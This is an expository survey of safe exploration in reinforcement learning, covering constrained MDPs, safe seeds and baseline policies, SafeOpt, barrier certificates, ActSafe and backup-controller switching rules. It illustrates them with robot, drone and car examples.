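# Safe starting policies and backup controllers in safe exploration

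## Why safe learning needs something to start from

Reinforcement learning is the study of machines that learn by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Safe exploration is the branch that studies how a machine can do this while keeping the harm it does within a stated limit, from the first trial onward. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and learning theory work on it, and its applications range from planetary rovers to the electrical stimulation of patients' spinal cords. Nearly every proof that a machine can learn this way assumes that it starts with some safe places, a safe way of behaving, or a controller that can bring it back from trouble. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), explains that such assumptions are needed because a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure written into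 the problem.

### A robot near a drop

A wheeled robot has to carry loads across a building site. One side of the site ends in a drop, and nobody has a map of where the ground gives way. The robot's state is its position and speed, its actions are steering and driving commands, and it receives a reward for each load it delivers. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the history so far. The *dynamics* describe how states and actions lead to later states, for instance how far the robot slides on wet clay after braking. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

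A *constrained MDP* has a second signal, cost, alongside reward. Let the cost be 1 whenever the robot falls and 0 otherwise. Writing $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$ over one episode (a working shift, say), the task is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the budget.

At first the dynamics are mostly unknown. Brunke and colleagues split them into a part that engineers already know, such as the mass of the chassis, and a remainder that must be learned from data. The *set of plausible models* contains all the dynamics that prior knowledge and data have not ruled out. On the first morning, it may contain one model in which the ground by the north fence is firm and another in which it crumbles. Measurements shrink the set. Some researchers also assign probabilities to its members. In *Safe Exploration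 in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) do this with what they call a belief over possible dynamics.

Theorists usually score a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it loses in comparison with a reference policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, take the best policy within the budget, $\pi^*$, as the reference and add up the shortfall over $K$ episodes:

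$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k} \right).$$

If this sum grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode approaches zero. After 10,000 shifts the total is on the order of 100 units, or a hundredth of a unit per shift. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of trials is the usual standard for success, but it is an odd standard for safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that it allows arbitrarily many mistakes, however severe, as long as the average regret goes to zero.

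### Three meanings of "safe"

In the simplest sense, the robot is safe if it never enters a forbidden state, which here means any state beyond the edge. A weaker definition limits the probability that it ever does.

Much of the theory instead defines safety as in the constrained MDP above, where expected cost must stay under a budget. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and say this one is popular because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same methods handle both.

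A limit on expected damage applies to the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, and going right ends both. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If the limit only has to hold on average, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, which also gives five units of expected damage. But a sixth of its runs end with no damage, and about 13% end with more than ten units.

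A limit on expected cost can still limit the probability of a violation if the cost is chosen carefully. The probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound. For a run of $T+1$ steps and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, it assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. If later steps are not discounted, this keeps the probability of any violation at or below $\delta$. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still fail the cost constraint. Suppose a robot falls in one shift out of a hundred and then stays in a forbidden state for fifty steps. Its chance of a violation is 1%, but it averages half a step per shift in forbidden states,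 while the constraint for a 1% limit allows only 0.01.

Safety can also mean remaining able to return. Suppose the robot rolls down a ramp that is too steep for it to climb. It has not fallen or incurred any penalty, but it may never be able to work again. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out of it. They count a policy as safe if, whenever the operator recalls the robot, some return policy would bring it home with at least a chosen probability. They argue that a list of safe states cannot replace this definition, and they construct a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one both use the same action in the same state. The two policies differ in what they do afterwards, and how often.

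A robot can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. The robot at the foot of the ramp satisfies a constraint on falls but cannot return, while a robot that crushes a cable on every trip can always return but may exceed its budget. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines two of these senses. In its test case, a rover on unknown terrain may visit a place only if the place is safe and safe routes lead there and back.

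Reading any theorem in this area also requires knowing when the constraint has to hold. In safe exploration, it has to hold during the trials themselves. By contrast, an engineer who trains the robot in a simulator can let it fall ten thousand times, since only the final policy will drive on real ground. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) treats exploration and the final policy separately. The learner first explores without a reward, under a cost limit that applies in every episode, and then has to produce a good policy under a cost limit that may differ from the first. Success at either stage does not imply success at the other.

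The other distinction is *how surely* it has to hold. Brunke and colleagues separate hard constraints, which hold whatever disturbance occurs, from probabilistic ones, and both from soft constraints that the designer merely encourages with a penalty. Published guarantees often stack these on top of each other. When Liu and colleagues prove "zero constraint violation", they mean

$$\mathbb{P}\left( V_c^{\pi_k} \le \tau \ \text{ for all } k \le K \right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

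So with high probability, every policy the learner runs has an *expected* cost within the budget. If the budget is 0.01 falls per shift, the robot could fall about ten times over 1,000 shifts without violating the theorem's guarantee. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot with a soft landing, but it is not what most people would understand by the phrase.

### Heaven or Hell

A robot stands at a gate with two tracks leading out. One leads to a depot where it earns a unit of reward at every step, forever. The other crosses ground that collapses and drops the robot into a pit, where it never earns anything. The tracks look the same, and the robot has tried neither and has no other information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

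There are two plausible models. In model A the left track leads to the depot, and in model B the right one does. The robot has no data before its first move, so any learning algorithm takes the left track with some probability $p$ that cannot depend on which model is true. Over $T$ steps its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ if A is true and $pT$ if B is true. These sum to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Choosing by coin toss minimizes the worst-case regret, but that regret still grows in proportion to $T$. More computing power or better inference would not help, because the only observation that could distinguish the models is the outcome of the choice, which the robot cannot undo.

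Letting the robot stay at the gate for half a unit of reward per step does not solve the problem. A robot that always stays there avoids the pit, but it gives up on learning and loses $T/2$ against the best policy under both models. Staying is also safe only if standing at the gate is harmless, and a robot that can rely on this already has prior knowledge about the site, which the problem excluded.

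The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but it leaves open what a learner can achieve when the environment has more structure or when someone gives the learner prior knowledge.

### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups: errors are recoverable, the learner has prior knowledge, and the learner can get outside help.

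The most common assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. If a crew lifts the robot out of the pit every evening and puts it back at the gate (a *reset*), a wrong turn loses at most one shift's reward, however many shifts follow. An MDP is *communicating* if some policy leads from any state to any other; papers on safe exploration often call this property ergodicity. In such an MDP the pit has a way out, and a mistake loses only the time it takes to find it. Plaut and colleagues also include a less obvious approach in this category, comparing the learner with the reference policy only from the states the learner has reached. By that measure a robot in the pit performs perfectly, since nothing it could do there would be any better. Resets are feasible in a simulator or a fenced laboratory, but mostly unrealistic on a building site. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving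 car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later.

With outside help, the robot asks a *mentor*, a person or system it can trust to act safely, and needs only one question to learn that it should take the left track. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can learn to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, as long as the right action in one state is nearly right in similar states.

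Prior knowledge narrows the set of plausible models before the robot moves, and it comes in forms that are easy to confuse.

A *safe seed* is a set of states, actions or parameters known to be safe before learning starts, such as the paved yard around the gate. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the learner starts somewhere safe. A single safe state is enough if some action leads back to it. Knowing only that the gate is safe doesn't help the robot judge the tracks, so they also assume that safety varies smoothly from place to place. The robot can then use measurements at one spot to draw conclusions about the next. They also assume that the robot knows where each move will take it, so it is uncertain only about the safety of the terrain. The required size of the seed depends on the method. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020)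 notes that earlier algorithms could start from a seed of any size, whereas its own guarantees need a richer one, which for linear constraints grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

A *safe baseline policy* is a complete policy known to satisfy the constraint before learning starts, such as the cautious delivery route that the site's old control program already drives. Huang and colleagues require it to be *strictly safe*, with an expected cost below the budget by a positive margin. The margin leaves room for errors in the estimated dynamics and for exploration, because their learner occasionally acts at random in the middle of an otherwise safe policy. If total cost is scaled to at most 1, acting at random with probability 0.01 at each of two steps can raise the expected cost by up to 0.02.

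A *backup controller* is a trusted controller that takes over when the learner's next action cannot be shown to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, define it together with a set of states from which it can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The learner's command is carried out if it would keep the system inside that set under every disturbance the model allows; otherwise the backup acts. For the robot, the backup could be a braking routine that works whenever the robot is slow enough and far enough from the edge, even if the routine cannot deliver loads.

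The old delivery route makes a poor backup because its record covers only shifts that began at the gate, not cases where the robot is already skidding toward the drop. The braking routine is a safe baseline only in the trivial sense that a parked robot breaks no limits.

Real proofs mix these ingredients. As Plaut and colleagues had observed in 2024, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues rests on a strictly safe policy known in advance, on periodic resets and on costs that the learner can observe. The classification therefore sorts assumptions better than it sorts papers. On which assumption a learner should chiefly rely, researchers have defended five positions:

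- Start from a set of states or a policy known to be safe, and widen it only as far as the evidence supports, as in SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.
- Let any learner act, however unreliable it is, as long as a trusted controller could still take over after its next action.
- Let the learner go wherever it can still get back from, since most lasting damage comes from steps that nobody can undo.
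- When no safe policy is at hand, accept some violations during learning and prove that their total stays under a fixed ceiling however long the learning lasts.
- Give the learner a mentor and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations, so that it can ask what to do instead of finding out by trial.

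## Growing outward from a known safe set

An engineer who doesn't know which settings make a drone fly best can usually name one sluggish setting that keeps it in the air, and this setting can serve as a safe seed. The smoothness that lets a rover judge one patch of ground from the next usually holds for controllers too, so small changes to the settings tend to produce small changes in the machine's behavior. A learner can therefore find out how far the safe region extends without leaving it.

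The alternative is to learn what is unsafe through unsafe trials. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) point out that many safe-learning algorithms discover what is unsafe only from the costs they record afterwards. These algorithms therefore can never reduce violations to zero. Even on a pendulum with a two-dimensional state, the ones Luo and Ma tested had at least 80 unsafe runs.

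### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, tunes a system that runs in separate trials. The original version treats safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several safety limits that need not be related to performance. In each trial the learner picks a setting $a$ from a finite list, runs the system, and gets noisy readings of the performance $f(a)$ and the safety quantities $g_i(a)$. A setting is safe if every $g_i(a)$ is at least zero.

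The learner first turns its readings into confidence bounds using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at every input, with a margin of error for each prediction. The model's *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, usually less the farther apart they are. For each setting $a$, the model gives a mean $\mu_n(a)$ and a standard deviation $s_n(a)$, from which the learner forms the interval $\mu_n(a) \pm \beta_n^{1/2} s_n(a)$. It keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so the bounds never loosen. The lower and upper ends of this overlap are $l_n^i(a)$ and $u_n^i(a)$.

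Next, the learner extends the safe set. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, an upper limit on how much any $g_i$ can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting $a'$ joins the set if, for every constraint $i$, some $a$ already in the set satisfies

$$l_n^i(a) - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0.$$

The learner chooses its next trial from two groups of safe settings. *Maximisers* could still perform best, because their upper bound on performance reaches the highest lower bound found so far. *Expanders* are settings where a reading at the top of the interval would certify at least one new setting as safe. The learner tries whichever setting in the two groups has the widest interval. Early on, this tends to be a setting at the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm spends its first trials almost entirely on exploration.

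Suppose the building-site robot must choose a speed $a$ at which to drive toward the drop before braking, and let $g(a)$ be its distance from the edge in metres when it stops. The available speeds go from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s in steps of 0.1. The engineers know that 1.0 m/s is safe and that each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the clearance by at most 0.2 m, so $L = 2$. For simplicity, we assume each clearance reading is accurate to within 0.1 m.

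| Trial | Speed tried (m/s) | Reading (m) | Lower bound (m) | Lower bound ÷ $L$ (m/s) | Fastest certified speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

A fourth trial at 1.9 m/s gives a reading of 0.1 m. The lower bound on the clearance is now zero, so the robot cannot certify any faster speed as safe. Even if the clearance were 0.2 m, the most that the reading allows, none would be left over at 2.0 m/s, so no expanders remain and the set stops growing. The robot therefore never tries 2.0 m/s, where it would have overshot the edge by 0.1 m. The number of maximisers also falls. If 1.5 m/s yields at least 40 deliveries a shift and 0.6 m/s at most 30, the robot has no reason to try 0.6 m/s.

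The safety proof is by induction. Suppose that every confidence interval contains the true value and that every setting in the current set is safe. A new setting $a'$ is added only if some $a$ in the current set passes the test above. The true $g_i(a)$ is at least $l_n^i(a)$, and $g_i(a')$ can be lower than $g_i(a)$ by at most $L\,\|a-a'\|$. The test therefore ensures that $g_i(a') \ge 0$, so the enlarged set is safe. The seed is the base case, which the proof needs because the rule can certify a new setting only from one already known to be safe.

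Everything then depends on the intervals. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they hold for all settings, all constraints and all trials at once if

$$\beta_n^{1/2} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)m} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $m$ is the number of functions measured in each trial, and $\gamma$ is the most information that the readings so far could have provided about them. $B$ is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, which grows with how rough the function is relative to the kernel. The result holds for any function whose norm is below $B$, even one chosen by an adversary. A single $\delta$ covers the entire run, so the risk does not build up from one trial to the next.

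The second part of their main theorem concerns performance. After a finite number of trials, the setting that the algorithm recommends is within $\epsilon$ of the best one that repeated use of the rule could certify from the seed if the learner knew the safety functions to within $\epsilon$. The required number of trials grows with the number of settings that could be certified this way and with $1/\epsilon^2$. The comparison excludes better settings that unsafe ones separate from the seed.

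Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, that had to shift its position by one metre. The algorithm could tune two controller gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive values that were certain to crash the quadrotor. It started with both gains at −0.4, which made the quadrotor fly badly but stably. In 30 trials it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and it never tried a setting whose performance fell below the safety threshold. When the same search was run on a different controller without the safety constraint, it eventually tried an unsafe setting.

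The flights are more direct evidence for the idea than for the theorem, because they used a variant with no Lipschitz constant and set $\beta_n^{1/2}$ to 2 instead of using the theorem's formula above. A fixed value roughly limits the risk in each trial, but the risk over a long run can be larger.

### When the seed is a region of states

SafeOpt reduces a whole run to one number per constraint, which keeps the mathematics simple. But As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) observe in *ACTSAFE* that methods that maintain a safe set explicitly, as SafeOpt does, suit only controllers with a handful of adjustable numbers. A learner that makes its own decisions during a run needs to know which *states* are safe, and a state can be harmless in itself but lead to unavoidable failure. A robot moving at 2 m/s toward an edge 20 cm away has not fallen yet, but no command can save it. Luo and Ma call such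 states irrecoverable. The seed therefore has to be an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller.

Control engineers have long built such sets with *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function $v$ gives every state a number that is zero at a target and positive elsewhere, and that decreases at each step while the controller runs. If $v$ decreases from every state with $v(x) \le c$, the system stays in that set and moves toward the target. The set is then part of the controller's *region of attraction*, the states from which the controller brings the system to the target. To begin, a learner needs a controller and some small $c$ for which $v$ is already known to decrease throughout the set.

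Let $x$ be the robot's sideways distance from the middle of its lane in metres, with $v(x) = |x|$. The model predicts that one step of steering will reduce $x$ to $0.7x$, but it could be wrong by up to $0.15x^2$, since the robot has little data from far out. In the worst case the next distance is $0.7x + 0.15x^2$, which is smaller than $x$ as long as $x$ is below 2. The robot can therefore safely move and collect data within two metres of the middle on either side. If the data cut the possible error to $0.1x^2$, the safe distance grows to three metres. The safe set grows as in SafeOpt, except that it expands through a better model instead of readings at the edge.

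*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) builds a learning method on this principle. As et al. credit it with guarantees similar to SafeOpt's but object that it needs a simulator that can generate transitions on demand, which is not available in ordinary learning from real runs. Luo and Ma add that it has to divide the state space into discrete cells. With 100 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional state space needs 10,000 cells and a four-dimensional one needs 100 million.

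Luo and Ma's own algorithm, CRABS, avoids the cells and drops the requirement that the system head for a target. It learns a *barrier certificate*, a function $h$ on states that satisfies three conditions for a given policy:

- $h$ is at least zero at the starting state.
- $h$ is negative at every unsafe state.
- From any state where $h$ is at least zero, $h$ is also at least zero at every next state that the model considers plausible.

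A run that starts where $h \ge 0$ stays there because of the third condition, and it never reaches an unsafe state because of the second. The seed is a complete policy that is safe but gets almost no reward. The engineers also have to specify which states are unsafe, but not which are irrecoverable. The argument relies on a *calibrated* model instead of a Lipschitz constant. A model is calibrated if its set of plausible next states always includes the real one.

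CRABS represents $h$ as a neural network whose form guarantees the first two conditions. For the third, it searches the certified region for states that have a plausible next state outside it, then corrects $h$ at those states through training. To gather data, the learner samples 100 variations on its current action and takes one that the model predicts will keep it inside the region. If it finds none, it takes the certified policy's action. As data accumulate, fewer next states remain plausible, so the third condition becomes easier to meet and the region can grow. Training also penalises $h$ for excluding states that the previous certificate covered.

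The induction is valid only if the third condition holds at every state in the region, and a search can miss some states. Luo and Ma also use five neural networks in place of the calibrated model and treat the networks' five predictions as the only plausible next states. They therefore do not claim an end-to-end guarantee.

Their evidence comes from experiments on four tasks they designed, each with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Three of the tasks reward the learner for coming close to the safety limit. In one of these, the cart has to swing the pole as widely as it can without letting it pass 1.5 radians, just short of horizontal. CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs on each task, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they had written by hand, it had many violations.

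Luo and Ma's count of zero violations excludes any violations that occurred while they were obtaining the initial safe policy. To get that policy, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learner for 100,000 steps, checked it every 10,000, and took the first version that was safe. The same learner committed many violations when they used it as a comparison. For two of the tasks, they also trained the initial model on 500 safe runs. Their result shows that a poor but safe policy can become a good one without further violations.

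Safety can also spread between states that are nowhere near each other. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. A step has the same effect on the walker's position on either rope, so practice on the low one provides knowledge of the high one. Their learner receives this kind of knowledge in advance. For any two state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ it has a map $\alpha$ that matches up their possible next states, and a number $\Delta$ that limits how much the transition probabilities differ:

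$$\sum_{s'} \left| T(s,a,s') - T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) \right| \le \Delta.$$

For the two ropes, $\Delta$ is zero. In general, if we know one set of probabilities from practice to within a total error of $e$, we know the other by analogy to within $e + \Delta$.

The method starts with a set of state-action pairs that includes the starting state, contains nothing dangerous, and lets the learner travel between any two of its states without leaving the set. The learner knows the rewards, which are negative exactly for dangerous actions, so it only has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. Unlike the SafeOpt descendants that assume deterministic dynamics, this method handles stochastic dynamics. It therefore needs stronger evidence that an action is safe, because an action that causes a fall once in a thousand times will eventually cause one if repeated. The analysis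 uses the smallest non-zero transition probability, $p_{\min}$. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.05 and the total error in the estimated probabilities is below 0.05, then any outcome with an estimated probability of zero must be impossible.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also prove a limit on the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best policy that keeps a safe way back to the seed. This limit is polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/p_{\min}$, and measures of how far ahead the learner plans and how long it takes to travel between states. On two small illustrative MDPs, the algorithm improved on existing methods in either safety or the amount of experience needed. The table of analogies is a demanding requirement, since someone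 has to know that two state-action pairs behave alike before the learner tries either.

### When the seed is a set of policies

A constrained MDP limits the expected cost of a whole policy, so the natural seed is a set of policies. As and colleagues assume that their algorithm, ActSafe, starts with a non-empty set $S_0$ of policies, each with expected cost at most the budget $d$. They also assume an upper limit $B$ on the norm of the dynamics, Gaussian noise of known size $\sigma$, and Lipschitz constants $L_f$ for the dynamics and $L_c$ for the cost.

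Their rule for growth has the same shape as SafeOpt's. Let $P_n(\pi')$ be the highest expected cost that policy $\pi'$ has under any plausible model. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if some $\pi'$ already in it satisfies $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$. With $e_t$ for the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, and costs of at most $C$ per step,

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left( \min\{L_c e_t,\, 2C\} + T C \min\{L_f e_t/\sigma,\, 1\} \right)\right].$$

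The first term covers the direct effect of a different action on cost. The second, which is much larger, covers the worst that could happen later because the action led to a different state. In a run of 50 steps with $C = L_c = L_f = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, if the two policies' actions differ by 0.001 at every step, $D$ is about 25, while the highest possible total cost is 50. Even a change this small therefore requires a trusted neighbouring policy with 25 units of budget to spare.

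This rule is too slow to be practical, and As and colleagues do not run it. They describe it as hard to evaluate in continuous spaces, but value it for showing that a learner must reduce its uncertainty about policies already in the safe set before it can add new ones. ActSafe therefore works in two phases. It first ignores the reward and runs the safe policies whose predicted outcomes are most uncertain, then it maximises reward. A learner that maximised reward from the start could get stuck, because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set and be reachable only through exploration.

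The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, its final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy reachable in a given number of expansions. The sufficient number of episodes depends on $T^6$, where $T$ is the length of a run, so doubling $T$ multiplies that factor by 64.

In simulation, with Gaussian-process models of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety constraint, though its caution lowered its final reward. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty and planned with its average prediction was unsafe. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues switched to neural networks and allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. After the warm-up, ActSafe still broke the constraint sometimes,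 but far less often than its competitors.

ActSafe requires finding the worst plausible model for each policy, which is generally intractable, so implementations use heuristics that its theorem does not cover. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap in the theory by using a finite number of randomly drawn models instead. If the learner draws enough models, one of them is very likely to be close to the truth, and in that case a policy that is safe by a small margin under all of them is also safe in reality.

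Their seed assumption is more explicit and stronger than ActSafe's. They assume a known kernel, a known rough model of the dynamics, and a known bound $B$ on how far the true dynamics can deviate from that model. Together these define a band of possible dynamics around the model. At least one policy must be strictly safe, by the same margin, under *every* function in that band. The prior knowledge must therefore imply that the policy is safe; safety under the true dynamics alone is not enough.

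To be within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, the number of models $M$ has to satisfy

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-k\left(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta)\right)}\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of state dimensions and $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the prior stays within $\zeta$ of its mean everywhere. With four dimensions, $B = 2$, $\varphi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this asks for about 1.5 billion models. And a $\varphi$ of 3 is generous. With runs of 50 steps, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 per step and a seed that is safe by one unit of cost, the theorem also requires $\zeta$ to be below 0.00002, where $\varphi$ would be far larger. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

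Given enough samples, every policy the learner runs meets the budget with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Unlike ActSafe, the learner has no separate exploration phase. Instead, each policy must pass through a minimum amount of model uncertainty, and can maximize reward subject to that requirement. The learner stops when no safe policy can meet the minimum, because it then has little left to learn about the policies available to it. At that point, its policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one connected to the seed by a continuous path of safe policies.

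In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five random seeds each, the algorithm satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Enforcing the constraint only on the average model led to violations in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then trained a neural-network version on recorded drives and tested it on a remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to get around a pile of tyres. Over three repetitions, it improved on the policy learned from the recordings and stayed within the safety limit, whereas a version that averaged over its networks had worse collisions. The theorem covers Gaussian processes, so it does not apply to the neural networks used on the car.

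### When nobody knows the constants

All of these proofs take a constant or a measure of similarity as given. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that a tight bound on the norm is notoriously difficult to obtain in practice, and that the Lipschitz constant, while easier to interpret, is typically unknown too. Also, an engineer who knows how fast safety can change from one setting to the next already knows much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

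If the assumed constant is too small, the method can certify unsafe speeds. Had the engineers on the building site assumed $L = 1$ when the true value was 2, the first trial at 1.0 m/s would have certified every speed up to 2.0 m/s, and the robot could have gone over the edge on its second trial. Trying 1.5 m/s first would not have exposed the mistake, because the readings at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s differ by 0.4 m, less than the 0.5 m that $L = 1$ allows. Two readings can prove that a constant is too small, but no number of readings can prove that it is large enough, since the steep stretch may lie at speeds the robot has not tried.

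The proofs need only an upper limit, so guessing high preserves safety, but it can also stop the safe set from growing. With $L = 20$, even a perfect reading of 1.1 m certifies only speeds within 0.055 m/s of the seed. That is less than one step on the dial, so the robot never leaves 1.0 m/s. A high guess for the norm bound $B$ causes a milder version of the same problem. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, raising $B$ from 2 to 10 raises $\beta_n^{1/2}$ from 3.5 to 11.5 and makes every interval more than three times as wide.

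Berkenkamp and colleagues handle the Lipschitz constant better, by doing without it. The kernel already encodes how smooth the function is, so the learner can count a setting as safe when the model's lower bound there is at least zero. They prove that the algorithm remains safe with the same probability, but they lose the proof that it explores everything within reach. The formula for the intervals still includes $B$, and someone still has to choose the kernel. They fix the kernel's parameters before the first flight and never fit them to the incoming data, because fitting them to data that the algorithm itself selected can produce intervals that miss the true function. The safety of the drone flights therefore depended on an engineer's judgement that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance a great deal.

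Other researchers estimate the norm or the Lipschitz constant from data. Tokmak and colleagues find that these methods are either heuristic or give guarantees that hold on average over a population of functions, which is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee for every function that satisfies the bound.

Their own proposal accepts a guarantee that holds on average over possible functions, and it doesn't need the constants. The user specifies how to generate random functions like the unknown one, for instance as sums of fixed building blocks with random weights. After each trial, the computer generates many such functions that agree with the data up to noise and uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the confidence bounds. If the real function comes from the same distribution, it will probably lie within these bounds. For 100 settings, one performance function and one safety function,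 about 4,500 samples give 99% confidence that the real function has at most a 10% chance of leaving the bounds anywhere. The building blocks may include jumps, which no Lipschitz constant allows. Jumps are needed to model, for example, a robot whose clearance drops suddenly at the speed where its wheels begin to slip.

Tokmak and colleagues used these bounds in a SafeOpt-style search to tune a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm. Starting from one safe setting, the search found a considerably better one within 20 trials and never broke a constraint. The theorem behind the bounds treats each trial separately, while SafeOpt's intervals hold for all trials at once. Tokmak and colleagues state that the theorem also depends on the chosen source of random functions. Engineers no longer have to specify a number that nobody can measure, but they do have to describe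 a population of functions that includes the real one. If the real function changes abruptly and the source produces only gradually changing functions, drawing more samples will not reveal the abrupt change.

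## Keeping a trusted controller ready to take over

The methods in the last section certify the learner's own settings or policies before it tries them. That can be slow, as with ActSafe's rule for approving new policies. Other researchers instead keep a backup controller ready and allow the learner any action after which the backup could still take over. The safety proof then depends on the backup rather than the learner, so an engineer can put a large neural network in control, and later retrain or replace it, without invalidating the proof. The backup can be simple enough to analyse, such as a braking routine or a linear controller, whose correction is proportional to the distance from a target.

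### The switching rule and its proof

A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller, starting there, would keep the system within its limits forever under every plausible model. At each step, the learner proposes an action, and a monitoring program computes every next state possible under the plausible models. If all of these states are recoverable, the system carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup's action.

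A simulation can't run forever, so the check also needs an invariant set within the limits, a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup's control. The simulation can stop once the backup has brought the system into that set from every plausible next state.

The safety proof is an induction over time. The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the learner's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable because the check covered it. If the action fails, the backup acts. Its whole route from the current state stays within the limits, and the next state is on that route, so the backup can continue from there and the next state is also recoverable. The proof holds for any learner, provided that the true dynamics are among the plausible models and the backup works in the invariant set.

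### A car that brakes too late

A car is driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. The invariant set consists of all states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle with its brakes on. The monitoring program checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks.

At 43 metres from the obstacle, the learner proposes to hold the car's speed. That would leave the car 41 metres away, which is enough room to stop, so the program allows it. At 41 metres the learner proposes the same action. That would leave the car 39 metres away, too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes now and the car stops a metre short of the obstacle. The check therefore has to come before the action and cover the state that follows it. A program that checked only the present state would have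 let the learner continue at 41 metres, and braking at 39 metres would have been too late.

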